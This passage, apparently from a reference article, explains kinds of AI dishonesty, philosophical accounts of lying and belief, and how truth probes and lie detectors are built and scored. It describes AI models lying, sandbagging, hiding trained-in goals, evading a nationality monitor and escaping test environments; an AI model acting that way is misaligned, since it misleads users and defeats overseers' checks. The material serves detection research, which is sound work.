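# Kinds of AI dishonesty and which of them leave internal traces

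## Six kinds of AI dishonesty and the terms that separate them

AI dishonesty covers the ways an AI system leads people to believe something false when it has the information to tell them the truth. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. People now give these systems long tasks and rely on the systems' own accounts of how the work went, so a false account can do real damage. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead humans.

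Researchers can record a language model's internal computations while it produces an answer, which they cannot do with a human suspect. Several groups have therefore built lie detectors that use these recordings, either alone or together with the model's words. How much these detectors can find depends on the kind of dishonesty.

### One failed test, six reports

Suppose a coding assistant has just run 42 tests on a program, and one failed. The log of the failure is still in the assistant's context, the text available to it while it writes. The user asks how things went.

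The plainest case is instructed lying. The operator, the company that deployed the assistant, tells it to report success whatever happens, and the assistant writes that all tests pass when some have failed. In learned lying, a model writes the same false sentence without being instructed to, out of a habit it picked up in training.

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability, or denying an ability one has. Here the assistant could fix the bug that causes the failure, but it leaves the bug in on purpose and presents the program as its best work.

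*Strategic omission* needs no false sentence. The assistant lists the 41 tests that passed, each of them correctly, and stops.

*Sycophantic agreement* begins with the user, who remarks "so it all works". The assistant agrees, because agreement is what the user seems to want.

In *motivated reasoning*, the problem starts earlier, in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Something other than evidence, perhaps a reward for finished jobs, biases that text towards concluding that the job succeeded. For example, after a test fails, the model might reason that the test depends on the network and networks are unreliable, so the failure was a fluke.

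In *self-deception*, the assistant comes to believe that everything passed, even though the log of the failure is still in its context. It would give the same answer if a researcher asked again without any pressure, a check known as neutral elicitation.

The user may end up with the same false belief in all six cases. In the last one the assistant has it too.

### What makes a statement a lie

Philosophers do not all agree on a definition of lying. The most widely accepted one has four conditions, which James Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

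A statement requires language or some other conventional sign, such as a nod or Morse code. Someone who wears a wedding ring without being married misleads people but does not lie to them. Keeping quiet is not a lie either, unless silence has an agreed meaning. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a California court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury after he failed to raise his hand in reply to questions, because his silence stood for a "no". Under this condition, the assistant that stops after 41 passing tests has not lied. The sandbagging assistant lies only when it calls the work its best, because leaving a bug in a program is not a statement.

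On the traditional definition, a lie must also be something the speaker believes is false, though it may turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him. Ibbieta lied by this definition, even though what he said was true and he deceived nobody about where his comrade was. Some philosophers would loosen the condition. Thomas Carson, for example, requires only that speakers not believe what they say, or that they think it is probably false. By that standard, an assistant would be lying if it declared success without looking at the log or having any view on whether it had succeeded.

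The addressee condition rules out lying to oneself, so self-deception needs a separate account. It also rules out lying to eavesdroppers. If two gangsters tell each other a false meeting time because they know the FBI is listening, they deceive the agents without lying to them. Language models raise a new problem for this condition, because a chain of thought may have no particular addressee. Hollinsworth and colleagues handle this by counting the reasoning as part of the context and looking for falsehoods only in the reply.

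Finally, the liar must intend the hearer to believe the statement. A child who claims to have no homework has lied even if the parent doesn't believe it, whereas *deceiving* someone requires that they come to hold a false belief.

### Whether a liar must intend to deceive

This last condition is the one philosophers dispute, and it is also the hardest to check in a machine. The dispute arises from lies that are not meant to be believed, which Roy Sorensen calls bald-faced lies. In one of his examples, a journalist visits an Iraqi hospital during the war, where patients in uniform are in plain view, and a doctor says "I see no uniforms". The doctor cannot hope to fool anyone, yet the remark sounds like a lie. Sorensen concludes that lying is simply asserting what one does not believe. He adds that a sentence counts as an assertion only if someone with nothing else to go on could believe it.

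Carson also drops the intent to deceive from his definition of lying, but he replaces it with *warranting*, which means promising or guaranteeing, openly or by implication, that a statement is true. In one of his examples, a student who cheated tells a dean that he did not. The student knows the dean will not believe him, but the dean punishes only those who confess. In another, a witness falsely denies having seen a murder because the defendant would otherwise kill him. The witness only needs to say the words, whether or not the jury believes them. Carson counts both as liars because they warrant what they say.

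It is unclear whether the replacement holds up. Sorensen objects that nobody can guarantee something that everyone present knows to be false, so the doctor in the hospital would not be lying under Carson's definition. Carson also holds that to warrant a statement is to invite others to believe it. Mahon, reviewing Carson's 2010 book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, cannot see how the witness could invite the jury to believe him without intending them to.

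Others defend the traditional condition that a liar must intend to deceive by disputing the apparent counterexamples. One reply is that the doctor asserts nothing. Harris, in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, treats some bald-faced lies as real but irrational attempts to deceive. *Can you lie without intending to deceive?* (2019) argues against the condition, using the example of a liar who is unable to deceive in any relevant sense.

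Nobody has won this argument, and research on AI can get by without a winner. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave intent out and look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false when it makes them. More exactly, let $C$ be the context before a model's reply and $S$ the set of statements that the reply asserts. The reply by model $M$ contains a knowing falsehood if

$$\exists\, s \in S:\ \mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C),$$

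that is, if for at least one of those statements the model believes, given the context, that it is false. (What it takes for a language model to believe anything is a hard question in its own right.) Ibbieta's accidental truth would qualify. Misleading truths would not. The assistant that follows its operator's instruction produces a knowing falsehood whether or not it has any aim concerning the user's beliefs, and that is a large practical advantage, since an experimenter can often establish what a model believes and can seldom establish what it intends.

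Lying is also only one way to deceive. In a 1977 article that AI researchers still draw on, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted eight. A deceiver can give someone a false belief, maintain one they already have, make them lose a true belief, or stop them from gaining one. Each can happen by commission, where the deceiver brings the result about, or by omission, where the deceiver lets it happen. If the user already assumed success, a list of 41 passing tests helps maintain a false belief. If the user had no view and draws no conclusion, the list only leaves them without a true belief, and Mahon notes the objection that this is ignorance rather than deception.

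According to Chisholm and Feehan, lying differs from other forms of deception because the liar primarily tries to give the hearer a false belief about the liar's own mind, namely that he believes what he says. If they are right, looking for a gap between belief and statement is a sensible way to find lies but a much less promising way to find other forms of deception.

### Errors, hallucinations and bullshit

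An assistant that reports "all tests pass" is lying only if it believes a test failed. If it misread the log, it made an error, though many people would say that it hallucinated. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define hallucination as content that is nonsensical, unfaithful to its source material or factually incorrect. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly describes it as content that lacks factual support, contradicts itself or is contradicted by the evidence. Read literally, both definitions also cover lies. The false report is unfaithful to the log whether the assistant misread the log or followed orders.

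These definitions compare the output with the world or with a document, not with what the model believes. The same paper similarly criticizes the usual tests for hallucination because they check only whether an answer is correct, and so treat a confident wrong answer the same as one expressed with appropriate doubt.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) draws the line between lying and hallucination with two probabilities:

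$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}), \qquad P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent}).$$

The "lying intent" comes from a prompt that either tells the model to mislead or gives it a goal that lies would serve, such as selling a product no matter what. The second formula applies only to questions whose true answer the model knows. Without this restriction, an honest mistake made under a sales prompt would count as a lie.

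Bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true. Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, argues that liars must think they know the truth, because they have to steer people away from it, but that bullshitters need not. His example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think him a patriot. He has no interest in planting false beliefs about American history, and what he says may even be true. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this indifference to truth and falsity "alethic indifference".

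*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that any process rewarded for sounding convincing, regardless of accuracy, fits Frankfurt's account of bullshit, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". This stretches his account somewhat, because Frankfurt's bullshitter always tries to hide what he is up to, and a process without aims has nothing to hide. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) goes further, claiming that AI systems are agents capable of bullshit in the full sense. It introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure their indifference to truth and classes sycophancy as a form of bullshit.

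That classification matters for detection because an assistant that answers "yes, it all works" out of pure indifference may have no contrary belief to find. Sycophantic agreement involves a knowing falsehood only when the model has its own view and overrides it, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Sorting by goal, object and mechanism

Shi and colleagues try to fit all of these phenomena into one scheme. They define deception as any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs in the people who receive it. This definition includes hallucination and does not depend on whether machines have minds. They then classify each case along three dimensions.

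The first distinction is whether the deception is goal-directed. Deception is *behavioural* if it is a side effect of training, as when a model invents a citation because training rewarded text that looks like one. It is *strategic* if the model selects the misleading output to advance an objective. Shi and colleagues call a case strategic only with evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and chose the output on that basis.

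The next dimension is what the output misrepresents. The seven possibilities are facts about the world and the model's confidence, reasoning, sources, capabilities, future commitments and objectives. Shi and colleagues reserve the last two for strategic deception.

The remaining dimension is mechanism. *Fabrication* produces false content, *omission* leaves out relevant truths, and *pragmatic distortion* misleads with statements that are technically true.

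They then used this scheme to survey benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models. An earlier version of the work, *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models*, covered 35 benchmarks. All of them tested fabrication (which that version called commission), and none targeted pragmatic distortion. The later survey covers 50 and finds a similar pattern. All 50 test fabrication, and 18% test omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but none makes it the main subject. Of the 50 benchmarks, 76% target deception of users and 16% target deception of evaluators. The evidence about AI dishonesty is therefore overwhelmingly about false statements, so a detector that is reported to work may not have been tested on other kinds of dishonesty.

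### Sorting by belief and output

However, the scheme groups together cases that differ in ways that matter for detection. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have no good information and produce a plausible sentence, or it may have mixed or negative evidence and agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Both cases are behavioural, involve fabrication and concern facts about the world, but only in the second is there anything inside the model that could contradict what it wrote. Classifying cases by goal-directedness doesn't capture this difference either, because a strategic omission can be as calculated as any lie even when the model believes every sentence it writes.

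To use a detector that compares belief with output, we need to sort the cases by that comparison. Here are the six reports again, with what each definition implies about the moment the assistant answers.

| Kind | What the assistant believes | What it asserts | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, instructed or learned | One test failed | All tests pass | Yes |
| Sandbagging | It could do better | This is its best work | Yes, in the claim about effort |
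| Strategic omission | One test failed | These 41 tests pass | No |
| Sycophantic agreement | One test failed | It all works | Yes, if the belief survives the user's remark |
| Motivated reasoning | Depends how far the reasoning has shifted it | The failure was a fluke | Open |
| Self-deception | All tests passed | All tests pass | No |

A *belief–output mismatch detector* flags an output when the model's internal state indicates that the model believes what it is asserting is false. An *internal trace* is broader: any pattern inside the model that distinguishes dishonest outputs from honest ones, whether or not it involves belief. A kind of dishonesty marked "no" in the last column may therefore still leave an internal trace. For example, an assistant that plans which facts to leave out might show internal signs of that planning. Similarly, Shi and colleagues expect strategically deceptive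 models in general to represent the correct answer, what their audience believes, and what they stand to gain by misleading that audience.

### Reading a model's internals

These patterns are in the model's *activations*. A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and these lists are the activations. They encode what the model has computed about the text so far, but no one can read them directly.

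A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. The simplest sort, a linear probe, takes the activations $h$ at one layer and one token and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers feed it many examples labelled honest or dishonest and adjust the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ comes out high for the dishonest ones. The language model itself stays as it was. A *follow-up probe* reads the activations while the model answers an added question, such as "did you lie?".

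Probes learn whatever separates honest from dishonest examples, which may not be honesty itself. If the dishonest transcripts are longer, a probe can score well by measuring length. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who assembled 163,016 transcripts for training, therefore controlled for length and number of messages.

Researchers mostly measure how good a detector is by its *AUROC*, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen dishonest case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A result below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score honest answers higher than dishonest ones.

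AUROC measures only ranking. Using the detector also requires a threshold above which it flags an answer as a lie. *Balanced accuracy* measures how well the detector classifies answers at that threshold. It is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers correctly passed. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector above flags two of three lies and passes two of three honest answers, so its balanced accuracy is 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 flags the third lie as well and raises balanced accuracy to 83%. The averaging matters because lies are usually rare. If 95 of 100 answers are honest, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

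Calculating any of these scores requires knowing which answers were lies. One way to know is to use a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology for a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can test detection methods on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One of them steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs. Two such models can give the same denial of the same goal, one falsely and the other truthfully, and a reader who sees only the replies cannot tell them apart. The researchers can, because they know which goal they trained into which model. But training a model to act on a goal does not guarantee that the model believes it has that goal, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that one of their eight did not believe it in the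 setting where they questioned it.

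## What it means for a language model to believe something

Anyone who says the coding assistant lied when it reported that all tests pass is making a claim about what the assistant believed. The meaning of that claim depends on which account of belief they use, and the main accounts differ on important cases.

### Belief as acting on a proposition

One option is to attribute beliefs to a model based on its behaviour. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) equates belief with what philosophers call acceptance, which is roughly acting as though one is certain that something is true. An agent believes a proposition $\phi$, in this sense, if it acts as though it knows $\phi$ is true and would have acted differently had it known $\phi$ was false. Without the second condition, an agent would count as believing any proposition that made no difference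 to what it did. The definition also lets researchers avoid arguments about whether machines have minds.

It gives an odd result in one of the paper's own examples, a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent, the target, then decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 points if the target does not attack, plus 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by bluffing but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack.

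The target never attacks, but would have attacked if it had known that the signaller was weak, so by the definition it believes that the signaller is strong. That seems right. But the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the definition a strong signaller does not believe that it is strong, even though it has just observed that it is, and a weak signaller does not believe that it is weak.

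If a belief must make a difference to behaviour, a bluffer that signals strength whether it is strong or weak has no belief about its strength. Ward and colleagues can still count it as a deceiver, because they require only that a deceiver *not believe* what it leads the target to believe. A knowing falsehood would require the bluffer to believe it is weak. An assistant whose operator tells it to report success whatever happens is in the same position as the bluffer. If the report is all it produces, its behaviour is the same whether or not a test failed, so it has no belief about the failure for the report to contradict.

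Seeing more of the assistant's behaviour would help. If it avoids the broken function in the code it writes next, its actions do respond to the failure. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider actions that contradict an agent's assertions the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. A model that only converses provides little such evidence, because all its actions are utterances.

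Smith and colleagues also define belief through behaviour, but more loosely. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. This works well for dogs because we know roughly what they want, so we can infer what they believe from what they do. We don't have that knowledge of a language model. An assistant that reports success may believe a test failed and want to please, or believe everything passed and want to be accurate. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can make any behaviour look rational, so attributing beliefs requires some standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances.

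Repeated choices can narrow down what a model believes. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between pairs of profiles. They then compare the attribute a model says mattered most with the one that best explains its choices.

### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a model. Economists infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, but this method may not suit a model, which cannot collect winnings and may have no preference for them. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses that mark to work out what to write.

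Herrmann and Levinstein reject some sceptics' argument that a language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. They say this confuses what training rewarded with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans ended up tracking the truth, at least some of the time, because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Whether language models also track the truth because it helps them predict text is an empirical question. To answer it, they propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

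*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model ought to know. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

*Coherence* means that the marks are logically consistent with one another. If the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false and a reworded version as true. It should mark a compound like "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as true only if it marks both parts as true. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent representation should not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence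 is not enough either, because a representation that tracked what is true in an imaginary world could be just as coherent as one that tracked what is true in ours.

*Uniformity* means that the representation works the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on cities and numbers also works on job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no general way to read them.

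Finally, *use* requires the model to rely on the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead. The change is evidence that the model was using the representation. In general, though, use is hard to test because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals. True beliefs make an honest model more informative, but they also make a deceptive model better at deceiving.

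In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) looked for representations that meet these standards. They found strong accuracy in large models. Altering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence that the models use these representations. Training the probes on diverse data gave directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, which is a weakness for lie detection because earlier probes had failed on sentences as simple as negations.

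Other people's beliefs are a harder case. If a capable model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, it answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that one mechanism stores the colour and another, a router, selects which colour the question calls for. The store does not seem to record whether a colour is a belief or a fact. When Steele and colleagues swapped its contents between belief questions and reality questions, the answers moved 87–95% of the way to the swapped colour in three models.

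The experiment concerned colours rather than markers of truth, so it does not refute Herrmann and Levinstein. But it suggests that a representation can accurately reflect a text's content and affect the output without being the model's own belief. An assistant's activations might represent "all tests passed" because the assistant believes it, or because the operator wants the user to believe it.

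### Working criteria for experiments

Hollinsworth and colleagues had to label a large number of transcripts and could not wait for a settled theory. They say that a model believes a statement $s$ in a context $C$ if any one of these holds:

- *Contextual evidence:* $C$ contains clear evidence for $s$, such as the output of a tool that states it.
- *Neutral elicitation:* $C$ contains some pressure that one would expect, given the model's training, to make it deny $s$, and the model affirms $s$ with high probability once researchers remove that pressure with the smallest possible change.
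- *Training:* the model performs well on training data that it could only perform well on by absorbing $s$.

Falsehoods that contradict evidence in the context are *contextual*, and anyone can spot them by reading the transcript. All others are *introspective*, and spotting them requires knowing something about the model.

Each criterion can give the wrong result. The log of the failed test is clear evidence in the context, so the assistant counts as believing that the test failed even if it misread the log and made an honest mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore rely on the model being competent enough to read the evidence correctly.

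Neutral elicitation assumes that the pressure changed what the model said but not what it believed. The user's remark "so it all works" may be pressure to agree, but it may also be evidence that the user has run the program and seen it work. An assistant that took the remark as evidence might have changed its belief.

The training criterion is in doubt for one model organism, which Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected did not believe it had its goal. Its makers had trained it to do badly on maths questions in English and to deny doing so. A probe barely distinguished its false denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.63, but the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the behaviour in the context. Their explanation is plausible, since a model could learn to get English maths questions wrong without learning any fact about itself. It is also convenient, because it lets them count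 the probe's low score as a success. However, they had kept only the false denials that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged as lies, so either the written reasoning was a poor guide to belief here or the probe missed real lies.

### Why trustworthy labels are scarce

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that difficulties like these are the main obstacle to research on deception detectors. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception and set aside habits like flattery, because developers can measure those habits and train them away, whereas a strategic deceiver might subvert the measurements.

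Their argument starts from the premise that calling something strategic deception means making claims about the system's beliefs and goals. A misleading output counts only if the system produced it in order to mislead.

They then argue that outputs with very different causes can look alike. A stick insect fools predators through the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. To test whether the dog is more like the poker player, the owner can act visibly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

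Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for summarising loan applications in a way that led a second copy of the model to favour certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a reflex. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex but think finding out would take further investigation.

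Role-play makes it even harder to label a model's statements as dishonest. Experimenters often get models to deceive by casting them as characters. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents, and the President asks about a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assures the President that everything is secure, but it also describes its own rigid posture and steady voice. It appears to be writing fiction, which isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked models about such prompts, the larger and newer ones mostly described them as implausible, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. That evidence is suggestive at best, since the question itself may lead a model to recognize that a scenario is unrealistic.

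Smith and colleagues' last premise is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba, it said that it was. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this apparent lie, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought it out of the MASK characters. This persistence is weak evidence of belief, because a determined liar would also stick to its story. Stronger evidence is that telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that Gemini was just obeying. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt seems to have changed Gemini's belief about what it was. Taken literally, the criteria used by Hollinsworth and colleagues might imply that Gemini believed both that it was Qwen, as its context stated, and that it was Gemini, as its training presumably taught it.

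If these premises are right, researchers have few examples of strategic deception that they can trust. A detector might already work, but nobody could show that it does without such examples. Smith and colleagues do not claim that detection is impossible, and they are more hopeful about agents doing realistic tasks, though innocent explanations can be hard to rule out there too. A coding assistant reporting on a real log is at least less likely to treat the situation as fiction.

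### Dropping intent, or reading the reasoning

One reply is to look only for knowing falsehoods, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, but that still requires knowing what the model believed. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may know that the answers are wrong, or it may have learned that the right answer is different for Alice. Role-play is also a problem. If a model knows that it is playing a character, it is unclear whether any of its lines count as falsehoods, or whether they all do, including the ones where the character tells the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their approach avoids many of these problems but not all.

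Smith and colleagues grant that a detector of knowing falsehoods could help catch strategic deception, for instance if someone questions the model afterwards and runs the detector on its answers. This questioning is essential when the model deceives by omission, because there may be no falsehood to detect until the user asks, for example, whether any test failed.

Another reply is to label examples using the chain of thought. If a model writes that it is going to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is hard to dispute. Smith and colleagues accept this method as sound for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out their reasoning. But the method labels any deception the model does not write out as "honest". A detector could then score well just by recognising deceptive wording in the reasoning, and its score would not show whether it could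 detect other kinds of deception. Future models may also reason more without writing, or write in ways that a monitor can't decode.

### The circularity of verifying a belief

All these approaches run into a circularity that *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes. To build a test for lie detectors, researchers need models that say one thing and believe another, but showing what a model believes while it says the opposite is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed in at least one setting. Because it leaves out lies that no existing method can expose, detectors may look better than they are, and no one knows by how much.

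Researchers can reduce the problem by verifying the belief with evidence that the detector does not see. Cooney and colleagues trained model organisms to reason openly about a hidden belief and deny it in their answers, then kept only transcripts whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. This selection allows a fair test of a detector that ignores the reasoning, but it favours a monitor that reads the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that monitor's strong performance to the selection.

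Cooney and colleagues' model organisms had also been trained on written reasoning, so they might have been reciting it. To check, the researchers set tasks that required the belief without mentioning it, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. A model that uses the feminine form while denying that it knows the user's gender is acting on a belief it denies having, as Ward and colleagues' definition requires.

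Cooney and colleagues sort the possible evidence of belief into what the model does, what its internals contain, and how the belief got there. They do not claim that any one approach is sufficient. How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. An auditor who uses it alongside other tools can tolerate a detector that picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying, but someone who wants to say with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some dangerous goal cannot tolerate that error.

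### Whether misleading someone caused the output

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asks for evidence that an output's power to mislead helped cause it, in addition to a belief that contradicts the output. Imagine a machine that flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like deceit, but the coin flips produced the plan to conceal the trade, and its power to mislead played no part.

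A language model's answers also depend on chance, because the model usually picks each word by sampling from candidates with different probabilities. Shkolnikov found that sampling sometimes produced a false answer even though the model had rated the true one more likely. If that rating reflects belief, the false answer is a knowing falsehood, but one due more to chance than to any tendency to deceive.

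Shkolnikov tested for a deceptive cause with a simulated stock trader that has received a tip about a merger and must report to a manager named Amy. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so concealing it cannot fool her, and in the other she does not. This applies the sceptical-owner test to a model. When Amy was unaware of the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B. The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. The result also does not show that the models had a deceptive goal of their own, since the prompt supplied the role and the situation.

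Shkolnikov also ran an experiment that bears directly on belief, asking models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When later asked what they had chosen, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had assigned a secret choice beforehand, they gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability.

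A later answer can therefore create the "belief" that it seems to report. This is a minor problem for neutral elicitation when the question is about a stable fact or something written in the context, like the failed test. It is much more serious when researchers ask a model about its earlier intentions or reasons, which the model may make up as it answers.

### Beliefs without a matching internal feature

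Even if researchers could agree on what a model believes, they might not find that belief in any particular place inside it. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. An opponent could usefully predict that it will play them, but the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one emerges separately from its search through possible moves. A model's deceptions might similarly form a clear pattern in its behaviour without sharing an internal cause that a probe could find.

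Herrmann and Levinstein would say that attributing beliefs to a model with no suitable internal representation is not very useful. Smith and colleagues hold that an explicit representation may be enough for belief but is not necessary, so a model could believe something, and lie about it, without a simple feature corresponding to the belief. The chess program shows only that this is possible, and Smith and colleagues do not think language models work in exactly that way. Mendozza and Søgaard's results suggest that models have usable representations of truth for many statements. The results do not directly show the same for judgements like "this is my best work", where the relevant fact is about the model itself and may not be stored anywhere until someone asks.

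## How a detector compares belief with output, and what it needs

If a model represents whether a statement is true, a detector can look for that representation and compare it with the model's output. The usual tool is a linear probe, and the meaning of its score depends on how researchers trained it.

### Building a truth probe

A truth probe estimates whether a model takes a statement to be true. To train one, researchers need statements that are indisputably true or false and that the model very probably knows about. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used 1,496 sentences that each place a city in a country, some correctly and some incorrectly, along with similar sets about Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers.

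Researchers feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer for one token, usually the last. The choice of token matters because a token's activations can reflect only that token and the ones before it. As Levinstein and Herrmann explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), when a model processes "The earth is round", its activations for "The" contain nothing about the rest of the sentence. The activations for "round" can reflect all of it.

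Marks and Tegmark also looked for where a model stores its judgement of whether a statement is true. They gave it the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and had it answer TRUE or FALSE. Then they reran the prompt, each time replacing the activations at one position and layer with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. The answer moved when they replaced the activations for the city's name or those just before the answer, as expected. It also moved when they replaced those at the end of the sentence, including its full stop, and they suspect the judgement is stored there.

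The remaining step is to fit the classifier, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, so that $p$ is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. One simple method sets $w$ to the average activations of the true statements minus the average of the false ones. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). Then $w = (2, 0)$, and setting $b = -4$ puts the boundary halfway between the averages. A new statement with activations (2.5, 4) scores $\sigma(2 \times 2.5 - 4) = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the probe rates it as more likely true than false. The second number has no effect because its average was the same for true and false statements.

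To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction learned from sentences about cities scored 0.85 on sentences about Spanish words, which is good evidence that the model uses something general. However, a direction that separated likely from unlikely text still scored 0.70, even though it was poor at classifying truth, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

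### Three ways to detect a lie with a probe

A truth probe gives only the model's verdict on a statement, so detecting lies with it also requires an explicit comparison between that verdict and the model's output. If the coding assistant asserts that all tests pass, and the probe gives that sentence a score of 0.05, the verdict contradicts the assertion and the detector raises an alarm.

Researchers can also train a probe on replies labelled "lie" or "honest". *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this with transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers by language models. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. The data covers about 450 statements for each of four models. No statement appears in both the training and the test data, so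 a probe cannot score well just by memorising which statements go with lies.

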